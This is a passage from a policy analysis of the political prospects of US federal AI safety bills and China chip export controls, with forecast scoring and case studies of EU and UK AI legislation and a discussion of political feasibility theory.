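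Democrats will still need four Republican senators to end debate. Hawley backed licensing in 2023, and Jerry Moran of Kansas co-sponsored Romney's bill, so they are the obvious senators to ask first. Finding two more to support MONITOR would be difficult. A power to block individual models has wider Republican support. The Senate draft that John Thune helped negotiate in 2026 included one before the talks stalled, but that draft also overrode some state laws, which the new bills don't do.

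The history of the FRONTIER Act suggests that change may lose Republican support. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version, which would have stopped states from adding new duties on the same risks. The November version leaves stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte is not a sponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking. He may have other reasons for staying off the bill, but he has supported preemption since the 2025 moratorium, and it was the main thing the earlier version offered his party.

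Some Republicans see state laws differently. Maloy, the only Republican behind SAFE, praised it for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Republicans who care about states' powers could vote for a bill without preemption. But they would also have to accept federal evaluators inside private companies, which many may like even less than preemption.

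Support from the large developers would make it easier for Republicans to vote for a bill, though the developers can't veto one. None of the proposals they have published or circulated goes as far as MONITOR. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* wouldn't let CAISI block a release. Anthropic's aviation-style proposal in June did include a power to block releases, but in October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. A sponsor who had counted on Anthropic's June proposal should ask the company for its position on the actual text of the sponsor's bill.

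Trump is the largest obstacle. He rejected licensing in the June order, and the White House has wanted a federal law mainly to override state laws, which none of these bills would do. But his own officials have restricted models, so he can't easily argue that the government never should. He might sign a bill that gave his commerce secretary an emergency power and left his existing powers alone, but he has much less reason to sign one that forced his officials to follow published standards.

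The estimates below are of how likely each bill is to become law by the end of 2027, in roughly its present form, if no major AI disaster happens first. They are judgements based on these positions.

| Bill | Congress passes it | Trump signs it or Congress overrides him | Becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | 25% | 35% | About 9% |
| SAFE AI Act | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| MONITOR Act | 8% | 15% | About 1% |

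FRONTIER has the best chance because it requires the least of developers and because Obernolte might return to it. SAFE has a Republican sponsor in the House, but it has many more provisions for opponents to attack, and its liability rules would concern companies and insurers that might ignore a bill about testing alone. The figures for MONITOR apply only if Congress keeps the approval requirement. Negotiators could quite easily turn that requirement into an emergency power and keep the bill's name, and Schiff's bill would then pass without creating a licence.

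The chance that Congress gives the government some power to block a model is perhaps 15% to 20%, higher than any of these figures, because the final text could combine parts of several bills. Narrower bills could attract supporters who won't accept a licence. In July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". If such a law passed, Congress could later decide who may order a developer to stop its model.

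All these estimates would be too low after a disaster. *GPS-Bench* found that a licence's chances rose tenfold after an imagined attack on the power grid, though that increase is probably too large for a Congress that needs 60 votes in the Senate. Nate Silver, an election forecaster quoted by Hashim and colleagues, predicted with medium confidence that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would rapidly change what politicians were willing to consider. Legislators would then probably use a text that already existed, so even a bill with a 1% chance in normal times can be worth drafting carefully.

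California could act sooner than Congress. The November recommendations from Governor Newsom's administration include a power to cap how much AI systems improve their own successors, and Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, plans to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. Trump can't veto a state law, and none of the three federal bills would override a stronger state law. His Justice Department could still challenge a California law in court, as it did in Colorado, so an estimate of California's chances should include the risk that a judge blocks the law before the state can use it.

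## Does a national-security argument make AI rules easier to pass?

In early December 2026, Congress was close to limiting which AI chips American companies may sell to China, while the bills that would let the government block a dangerous model had little chance of passing that year. Supporters of the chip limits argue that China's military could use the chips against the United States. That argument wins over some legislators who oppose most other AI rules, and it gives the chip limits legislative routes that ordinary technology bills don't have.

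### Why the argument can work

House Speaker Mike Johnson, who thought AI companies could regulate themselves, said in November that he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips (The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). The two views are compatible if he sees chip controls as defense against a rival and not as business regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants strict AI rules, made the same distinction at a December 3 hearing. "No matter your view of AI regulation generally," she said, she had never met an American who wanted China's military to use American AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

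A security bill may also go to different committees, which helps only if their chairs are more supportive. Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs handle export controls, so a bill on chip exports doesn't have to pass through the Senate Commerce Committee, where the talks on frontier models stalled.

Supporters sometimes don't need a bill, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch decide which goods need an export licence. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it has no comparable power to order a safety audit.

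Finally, supporters can attach AI rules to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The 2018 act became law this way. But when a provision falls outside the Armed Services committees' subject, negotiators normally seek consent from the chairs of the committees that would otherwise handle it. A sponsor who attached a frontier safety bill would therefore still need the Commerce chair's consent.

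### Four years of controls without a vote

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip worked on. Nvidia's A100 met the data threshold exactly and scored 4,992, from 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

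Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. BIS took a year to close the loophole. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended chip export controls to most of the world with its "diffusion rule", partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The rule would have let eighteen close allies buy chips freely, capped sales to about 120 other countries, and kept China under the existing restrictions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply, and called it too bureaucratic.

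The government has also changed its mind several times about Nvidia's sales to China:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration restricts the A100 and the newer H100 |
| October 2023 | It restricts the A800 |
| April 2025 | Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 |
| August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow the stronger H200, for a 25% share |

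None of these decisions needed a vote in Congress, so the controls could start quickly and the president could relax them just as quickly. The revenue shares also weakened the security argument, since a chip that could help China's military is just as dangerous when the US Treasury earns money from the sale.

### From GAIN AI to the 2026 defence bill

Congress first tried to take some of these decisions away from the president in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. The Senate included it in the defence bill it passed 77–20, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. House and Senate negotiators then dropped the provision, which the White House had resisted and Nvidia had lobbied against.

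Limits on American investment in Chinese military technology survived the same negotiations, as Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* had predicted. Neither the investment limits nor the chip provision was in the House version, so comparing the House and Senate texts would have suggested the same result for both. The White House's position was a better guide to which provision would survive.

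The chip controls in the 2026 defence bill began in a similar way. According to MeriTalk, the House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44–12 in June, without the controls that senators later proposed. On July 14 a Republican senator from Indiana announced that he had "secured" one of them (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). The next day his office posted a more cautious article, which reported that three chip bills would go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes from the senators in charge of the bill, but that much was still in flux (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026)).

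| Bill | Main provisions by December | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; limits on remote use; 30 days for Congress to block other licences | The ban may expire in 2028 |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Buyers may refuse to cooperate |
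| MATCH Act | Limits on foreign firms' sales and servicing of chipmaking tools in China | It depends heavily on the Netherlands and Japan |

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften these provisions.

House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

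The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had endorsed the chip measures for the first time that morning (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

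It is hard to say how much of this progress came from the security argument and how much from the scandal. The three bills entered the Senate package four months before Huang resigned, so they had already got about as far on the security argument as GAIN AI did in 2025. But GAIN AI failed at the next stage, with the same argument and under the same president and party control. The scandal probably helped the three bills most at that stage, because it made siding with Nvidia embarrassing.

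President Trump could still object. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). But Senator Banks's office presents the senator's bill as writing Trump's own policy into law. Trump already keeps Blackwell chips from China, so a ban on them is close to what Tsebelis calls his ideal point. The 30-day window is further from it, because it would let Congress interfere with Trump's licences. Even that may be a small concession, since Congress has a similar window for foreign arms sales, where the president can veto its objections, and has never used it to stop a sale.

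In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military funding. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Scott's approval justifies a higher figure. If the final text has an 85% chance of containing the Blackwell ban, and a bill containing it has a 95% chance of becoming law, the ban has about an 81% chance of becoming law. These figures are judgements, but they are far above the 9% estimated for the FRONTIER Act.

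### Who would enforce the controls

An export ban works only if BIS can find out where the chips go. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. At that time BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, a common route for smuggled chips.

Nvidia can't easily stop chip smuggling for the government. It sells many of its chips to computer makers, which sell machines to data centres, which rent them to users. Huang told senators that these users are "not my customers". In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that no company alone could stop smuggling.

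Location tracking could make one inspector more useful. In a common design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can be at most about 400 kilometres of cable away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shanghai. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, but the inspector then knows to look for that chip first. Nvidia has begun to require some cloud companies abroad to use its own tracking software, although Huang warned that not every customer or country would accept it.

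Tracking can't catch a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the chips are where they should be. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict such rentals, but officials would then have to check the renter's identity, which a shell company may hide.

Enforcement also depends on whether BIS is willing to act. Lawmakers have criticised the administration for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, The Korea Times reported. Commerce later restricted seven Asian firms, but documents showed that it had also approved huge sales to Chinese companies (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). More inspectors wouldn't stop sales that the department itself has licensed. So the new law is probably much less likely to be implemented than adopted, though the Blackwell ban would take one decision away from the department.

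### China as a reason for fewer rules

People who want to sell more chips abroad use the same argument. In his statement to the Senate, Huang started from the premise that America must win the global AI competition and concluded that the world should build its AI systems on American technology. At the hearing he argued that American companies should be allowed to compete in China by selling older chips. The reasoning is that otherwise Chinese chipmakers will get the customers and use the money to catch up.

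Opponents of domestic rules make a similar case. When Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill in late 2025, Trump warned that America's lead in AI wouldn't last if fifty states made the rules. Sam Altman made much the same argument against requiring government approval of models.

An analyst can predict which side the China argument will help by asking whose developers a rule would slow down. A chip control costs Nvidia money but mainly slows Chinese developers. A safety audit slows American developers, so its opponents usually benefit more from the argument. There are exceptions, such as a rule that makes developers protect their models from theft.

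Supporters of an audit can also reply that the delay is small. If American developers are eight months ahead, for example, a 30-day audit would cut their lead by about an eighth, or by less if the company keeps working on its next model meanwhile.

Some groups use both safety and national-security arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for domestic safety rules, yet it praised the Senate amendment for protecting America's "competitive edge in AI" (Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). This may help the group win Republican support for chip controls, but Republicans can quote the same phrase against it when it asks for audits.

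### Does the argument persuade voters?

Few experiments have tested national-security arguments for AI rules. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message about competing with China, a warning about the risks of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or neutral text. Everyone then rated two statements, one for more investment in military AI and one for cooperation with China. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Those who read the arms-race warning agreed significantly more with cooperation than with military investment. Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask about safety laws, and they ran the survey before most people had used a chatbot.

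Research on climate change suggests that a national-security argument could backfire. Teresa Myers and colleagues (2012) had Americans read about climate change as a problem of the environment, public health or national security. The health version was the most likely to make readers hopeful, while the security version seemed to anger people who already doubted climate change. Sceptics of AI regulation might react the same way to a security argument they see as a trick.

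A campaign could test a security argument by polling random groups of voters on its bill and giving the argument to only one group. With 1,000 people in each group, it could reliably detect a difference in support of about six percentage points but might miss a smaller one. The result would matter less than legislators' own reactions, since hardly any voters follow chip policy.

### What the argument costs

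A security argument shifts attention toward risks that involve weapons or foreign enemies. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the US institute also dropped "safety" from its name and became CAISI, with instructions to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The change may have helped CAISI survive under a president who had promised to undo Biden's AI policy, but it didn't prevent White House interference.

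A sponsor can compare the gain in votes with the loss in coverage. Suppose an audit bill covers five harms and has a 20% chance of adoption, while a version limited to cyberattacks and biological weapons has a 40% chance. If all five harms matter equally, the broad bill is better, at 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 against 0.40 × 2 = 0.8. The narrow bill is better if each of its two harms matters more than 1.5 times as much as each of the other three.

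Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether a rule works. US law keeps most information about individual export licences confidential. Commerce had approved Nvidia and AMD sales, and the public learned about some of them only because Congress released the information in November (Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)).

Rules that rest on the president's security powers also depend on who is president and what else that person wants. Trump has been negotiating with China on trade, and Democrats pressed him over export controls when he met President Xi Jinping in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A statute would make the Blackwell ban harder to trade away, but perhaps not for long. If Trump signed it in late December 2026, the 18 months would end in June 2028,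 while he was still president.

The controls may also make an agreement with China on AI safety harder to reach. China's embassy condemned the three bills in July and urged the US to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Legislators who called China an enemy to pass a chip bill may find it awkward to support a treaty with it later. But the US and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the US still signed several arms control treaties with it. Tracking built to catch smugglers could even help the US and China count each other's chips under an agreement, if China were willing to accept tracking of its own chips.

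## Where did feasibility judgments prove wrong?

Estimates such as 9% for the FRONTIER Act or 81% for the Blackwell ban are useful only if such estimates usually prove roughly right. Few people who work on AI policy publish dated forecasts, so there isn't much to check. But prediction markets have covered several of the main disputes since 2024, and some analysts and officials have publicly said what they expected.

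### What people predicted

After California's legislature passed SB 1047, traders on Manifold, a website where people mostly bet play money, at first gave a veto about even odds. In the online discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant asked why the figure was so high when Governor Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills. Someone who seems to be Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, put the chance at 80%, arguing that Newsom wouldn't want to anger large technology companies or Nancy Pelosi and had little to gain by signing. Another trader guessed 60% but admitted that his bet was largely an emotional hedge, so the price didn't reflect only what traders believed. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* later showed a 77% chance of a veto.

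In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected California to regulate particular uses of AI next. He thought Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored small models was an excuse, but that his complaint about high-risk uses showed what he planned to do. Mowshowitz was right that Newsom would sign an AI bill, but that bill, SB 53, covers frontier models regardless of how people use them.

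The probability on Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stayed close to 50%. The question was broader than SB 53, and only 17 people traded on it before it closed. The probability on a related question about New York rose from about 25% to 63% before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

Much of the argument about the ten-year moratorium among traders in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) concerned the Byrd rule, which keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of budget bills. One trader was right that the clause would fail but wrong about what would stop it. The trader thought it could pass only if the Senate in effect ended the filibuster, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on such rules, let a revised clause stay in the bill, and senators then voted to remove it.

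Policy analysts did fairly well on preemption. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, expected the dispute between the states and Congress to continue. That September, another of its analyses (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) noted that Congress doesn't usually override state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. The Institute for Law & AI reached a similar conclusion while Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defence bill. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* checks an annual industry report's bolder prediction that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional.

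| Date | Source | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Manifold | 26% that SB 1047 becomes law | Newsom vetoed it |
| Autumn 2024 | Mowshowitz | California will regulate uses of AI | Wrong about SB 53 |
| Before July 2025 | Manifold | 47% for a California AI safety law in 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53 |
| Before July 2025 | Manifold | 24% for a New York AI safety bill in 2025 | Hochul signed the RAISE Act |
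| July 2025 | European Commission spokesman | No pause in the AI Act | The Commission proposed one in November |
| July 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | The preemption dispute is unlikely to recede | Right |
| Late 2025 | LawAI | A new moratorium needs substantive federal policy attached | Right so far |
| Late 2025 | State of AI | Trump bans state AI laws by order; the Supreme Court objects | He issued an order without a ban; no ruling yet |
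| September 2026 | Senator Kennedy, quoted by Everett and Gold | An AI bill is impossible before the midterms | Right |

### Scoring the market forecasts

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. For each question, the scorer subtracts the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

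The 26% forecast for SB 1047 gives a squared error of (0.26 − 0)² = 0.068. The table adds four other questions, including one about SB 942, a California law on labelling AI-generated content that Newsom signed in September 2024. The 5% forecast for a federal law comes from *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probabilities without betting. SB 942 and the federal law have the same forecast in both columns.

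| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Happened? | Earlier error squared | Later error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 50% | 26% | No | 0.250 | 0.068 |
| SB 942 becomes law | 61% | 61% | Yes | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 51% | 52% | Yes | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| New York AI safety bill in 2025 | 25% | 63% | Yes | 0.563 | 0.137 |
| Federal AI regulation law before 2026 | 5% | 5% | No | 0.003 | 0.003 |
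| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.24** | **0.12** |

The earlier forecasts were barely better than guessing 50% every time. The later ones were twice as good, but almost all of the improvement came from SB 1047 and New York. A forecast based on Newsom's usual veto rate would have given SB 1047, which he vetoed, an 85% chance of being signed, for a squared error of 0.72, compared with 0.04 for Nanda's estimate.

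Forecasts made after an event can make a forecasting platform look far more accurate than it was. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows a 3% chance for the moratorium, and Metaculus shows 0.1%. Both figures appear to date from after the Senate removed the moratorium, so the table excludes them.

Three federal questions were still open in early December 2026. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, on federal preemption of state AI laws, stood at 24%, down from 38%. *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* stood at 27% on Polymarket, where people bet real money, and Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 26%. If none of these happens, the average over all eight questions will fall to 0.10. But most federal bills fail, so these questions may be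 too easy to reveal much skill.

A forecast on the third question can also be right and still miss important government action, because the question covers only laws and executive orders that put a new safety requirement on a private company. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 through a letter from the Commerce Department, which is neither a law nor an executive order.

### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

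By October 2023, negotiators on the EU AI Act had roughly agreed that developers of general-purpose models should have binding duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then objected, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting on November 10. About a week later, the three governments proposed in a joint paper that developers instead describe their models in a standard form and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. France and Germany also hoped their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, could compete with American developers.

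A forecaster who counted votes in the Council would have had good reason to expect the binding rules to fail. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with 35% of the EU's population. The three countries have about 47%, so they needed only one more country, however small, to join them. Press reports warned that the whole Act might collapse.

Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have to provide technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations would also have to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. President Macron criticised the deal three days later, but in February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

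The vote count didn't account for Parliament, which also had a veto and insisted on binding rules. The three governments wanted much of the rest of the Act, which the European elections of June 2024 would have delayed by many months if the talks had failed. They also won concessions: lighter duties for most open models, a threshold high enough to spare most European start-ups at first, and a code of practice that developers could use to show that they complied. A forecast that Parliament's own version wouldn't survive would have been correct. The mistake was to treat the joint paper as the three governments' minimum terms, when it was closer to their preferred outcome.

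### The UK's promised bill

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, and that July it won a majority of more than 170 seats. According to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the new government was expected to announce an AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, but withdrew it at the last minute. Only a sentence about seeking appropriate legislation remained in the speech.

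Most people still expected a bill. In September 2024, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* stated that the government was drafting one. The bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a separate public body. The paper advised ministers not to rush. In November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised legislation within a year. He had earlier said that Labour would make frontier laboratories release their safety data, a statement that PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* later cited.

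That year ended without a bill. Press reports in February 2025 linked the delay partly to ministers' wish to stay in step with the Trump administration. Kyle moved to another department in September. By March 2026, the AI minister thought the testing institute needed no extra legal powers because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong, according to Hersey's (2026) *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*.

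Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and split technology policy between several departments (Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). In September, ministers admitted they hadn't found a place for parts of the old technology department (Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The same month, more than 70 members of Parliament asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the government refused (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

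The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on October 8 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in the same article thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who copies unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but probably not a criminal charge.

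Four days later, the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that ministers would consider AI protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Within days, the government proposed a new clause for that bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

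On November 18 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps, including that the government had no legal right to examine models and developers had no duty to report incidents. The promised bill had not appeared more than two years after the election, though the cyber bill may serve some of its purpose.

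Ministers had published no text or firm date for the bill promised in 2024, and could drop it without losing a vote. Veto-player analysis would still have made the promise look safe, because the government controlled the House of Commons timetable and had more than enough votes, and nearly all British government bills pass once ministers introduce them. Expecting a bill was also reasonable because British governments keep most of their manifesto promises, at least in part.

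### What caused the errors

Some of these eight misjudgments come from the table of predictions, and others come from disputes where people drew a conclusion without publishing a forecast. The third column shows whether people overestimated or underestimated the rule's chances.

| Judgment | Likely cause | Chance of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom will probably sign SB 1047 | Counting votes but not the last veto | Too high |
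| Senators may introduce a frontier bill within days (September 2026) | Mistaking an announcement for a commitment | Too high |
| The UK will have a frontier AI bill by late 2025 | Mistaking an announcement for a commitment | Too high |
| The EU's high-risk duties will start in August 2026 | Reading passage as implementation | Too high |
| Binding EU rules for general-purpose models are dead | Treating governments' positions as fixed | Too low |
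| California will regulate uses instead of frontier models | Treating Newsom's position as fixed | Too low |
| The Trump administration won't hold back American models | Ignoring executive action | Too low |
| New York probably won't adopt an AI safety law in 2025 | Unclear | Too low |

Claims that government review before release was politically impossible are hard to score, because people rarely gave a date or a probability and often only implied the claim. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Sam Altman's warning to the Senate about licensing that May was an objection, not a forecast. Anyone who concluded from such remarks that Congress wouldn't pass a licensing law has been right so far, but the conclusion that officials wouldn't restrict a model had proved wrong by June 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus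 had given a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models by January 2029.

Four of the wrong estimates were too high and four were too low. Six of the eight people or groups who made them seem to have taken official statements or timetables too literally. They overestimated the chance of something happening when officials promised it and underestimated it when officials opposed it. Most of the correct predictions were that Congress would not act, or would not act in a particular way, as the low passage rate of federal bills would suggest.

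Eight cases are too few to support a rule about forecasters in general. Four of the eight errors were overestimates. If the errors were independent, that would be consistent with a true share of overestimates anywhere between about 16% and 84%, but they aren't, since Newsom decided two of the cases. Surprising outcomes also attract more attention than expected ones, so a list of well-known disputes probably contains a higher share of errors than a random sample of AI bills would.

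## Is feasibility a fixed limit or something advocates can change?

Several of the forecasts that proved wrong treated a politician's position as fixed when it could still change. Campaigners for AI rules must make a similar judgment when they choose between asking for what legislators will accept now and trying to change what they will accept. The choice depends on which obstacles can change, and philosophers have developed a way to sort them.

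### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that something is feasible if people could bring it about. They distinguish hard constraints, which rule an option out, from soft constraints, which only make it less likely. Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints. Economic arrangements, institutions and culture are mostly soft, as are most of the political constraints that Majone wanted analysts to name. In AI governance, the impossibility of recalling a model that thousands of people have downloaded is a hard constraint, while Republican senators' opposition to audits is a soft one because they might change their minds.

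Some hard constraints don't last. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) gives the limits of a budget or a workforce as examples. If CAISI has the staff to test only ten models a year, it can't test fifteen this year, but it might be able to in 2028.

For soft constraints, Lawford-Smith measures how feasible an outcome is by the chance that it happens if someone takes the best action open to them:

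feasibility of an outcome = P(outcome | best available action)

The formula assumes that the person tries, so someone's unwillingness to act makes an outcome less feasible for everyone else but not for that person. House Speaker Mike Johnson could schedule a vote on a frontier bill tomorrow, so a vote is highly feasible for him even if he doesn't want one. If he said such a bill couldn't get a vote, he would be describing his own choice. For a campaign group, though, his reluctance is a soft constraint.

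The 9% estimate for the revised FRONTIER Act is a guess about what people will do, so the forecaster has to account for their reluctance to act. Lawford-Smith's formula instead gives the chance of success if a particular person or group does its best.

The philosopher David Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that this approach overlooks what stops people from trying. For example, an aide who expects a licensing bill to fail may never show it to the senator. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, partly answers the objection by asking whether people can decide to act and keep acting, as well as whether the action would work.

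What is feasible also depends on what people do beforehand. Lawford-Smith's example is citizens who can't vote yet because they haven't registered, but could easily do so before the election. Similarly, CAISI probably couldn't run a licensing system in 2027, but it might be able to in 2029 if Congress paid for it to hire testers in the meantime. Gilabert argues that people sometimes have a duty to take such preparatory steps. He warns against both chasing goals that have almost no chance and treating a bad situation as fixed when people could change it.

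### The Overton window

Campaigners now often justify ambitious demands with the "Overton window", an idea that Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed in the mid-1990s. His colleague Lehman (2009) explains that Overton arranged the possible policies on a subject by how much government intervention they involved. At any time, only a group of neighbouring policies on this scale is politically acceptable, and politicians who choose a policy outside this window risk losing the next election.

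Lehman argues in *The Overton Window* that advocates can shift the window by persuading the public, though he calls the window an imperfect but helpful idea. In his account, social change leads to political change and then to new policy, and politicians mostly react. This process is slower than people often imply when they talk as if anyone could move the window by demanding something extreme.

The Overton window describes political feasibility better than it explains it. Analysts infer the window's position from what politicians support, so they can't then use that position to explain the support. Licensing seemed to be inside the window in 2023, when Sam Altman asked the Senate for it, and outside the window in 2025, when he opposed it. By December 2026, a senator had introduced a licensing bill.

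Researchers have tested some narrower claims. In six survey experiments on American policy, respondents who were also shown an extreme proposal tended to see the mainstream proposal on the same side as more centrist, and they supported it more than respondents who weren't. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin found that people punished someone less for expressing a xenophobic view where that view was more popular. By analogy, a legislator may find it easier to support a pause in AI development once polls show that many voters want one. But neither result shows that an extreme demand changes what a legislature passes.

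### The case for modest demands

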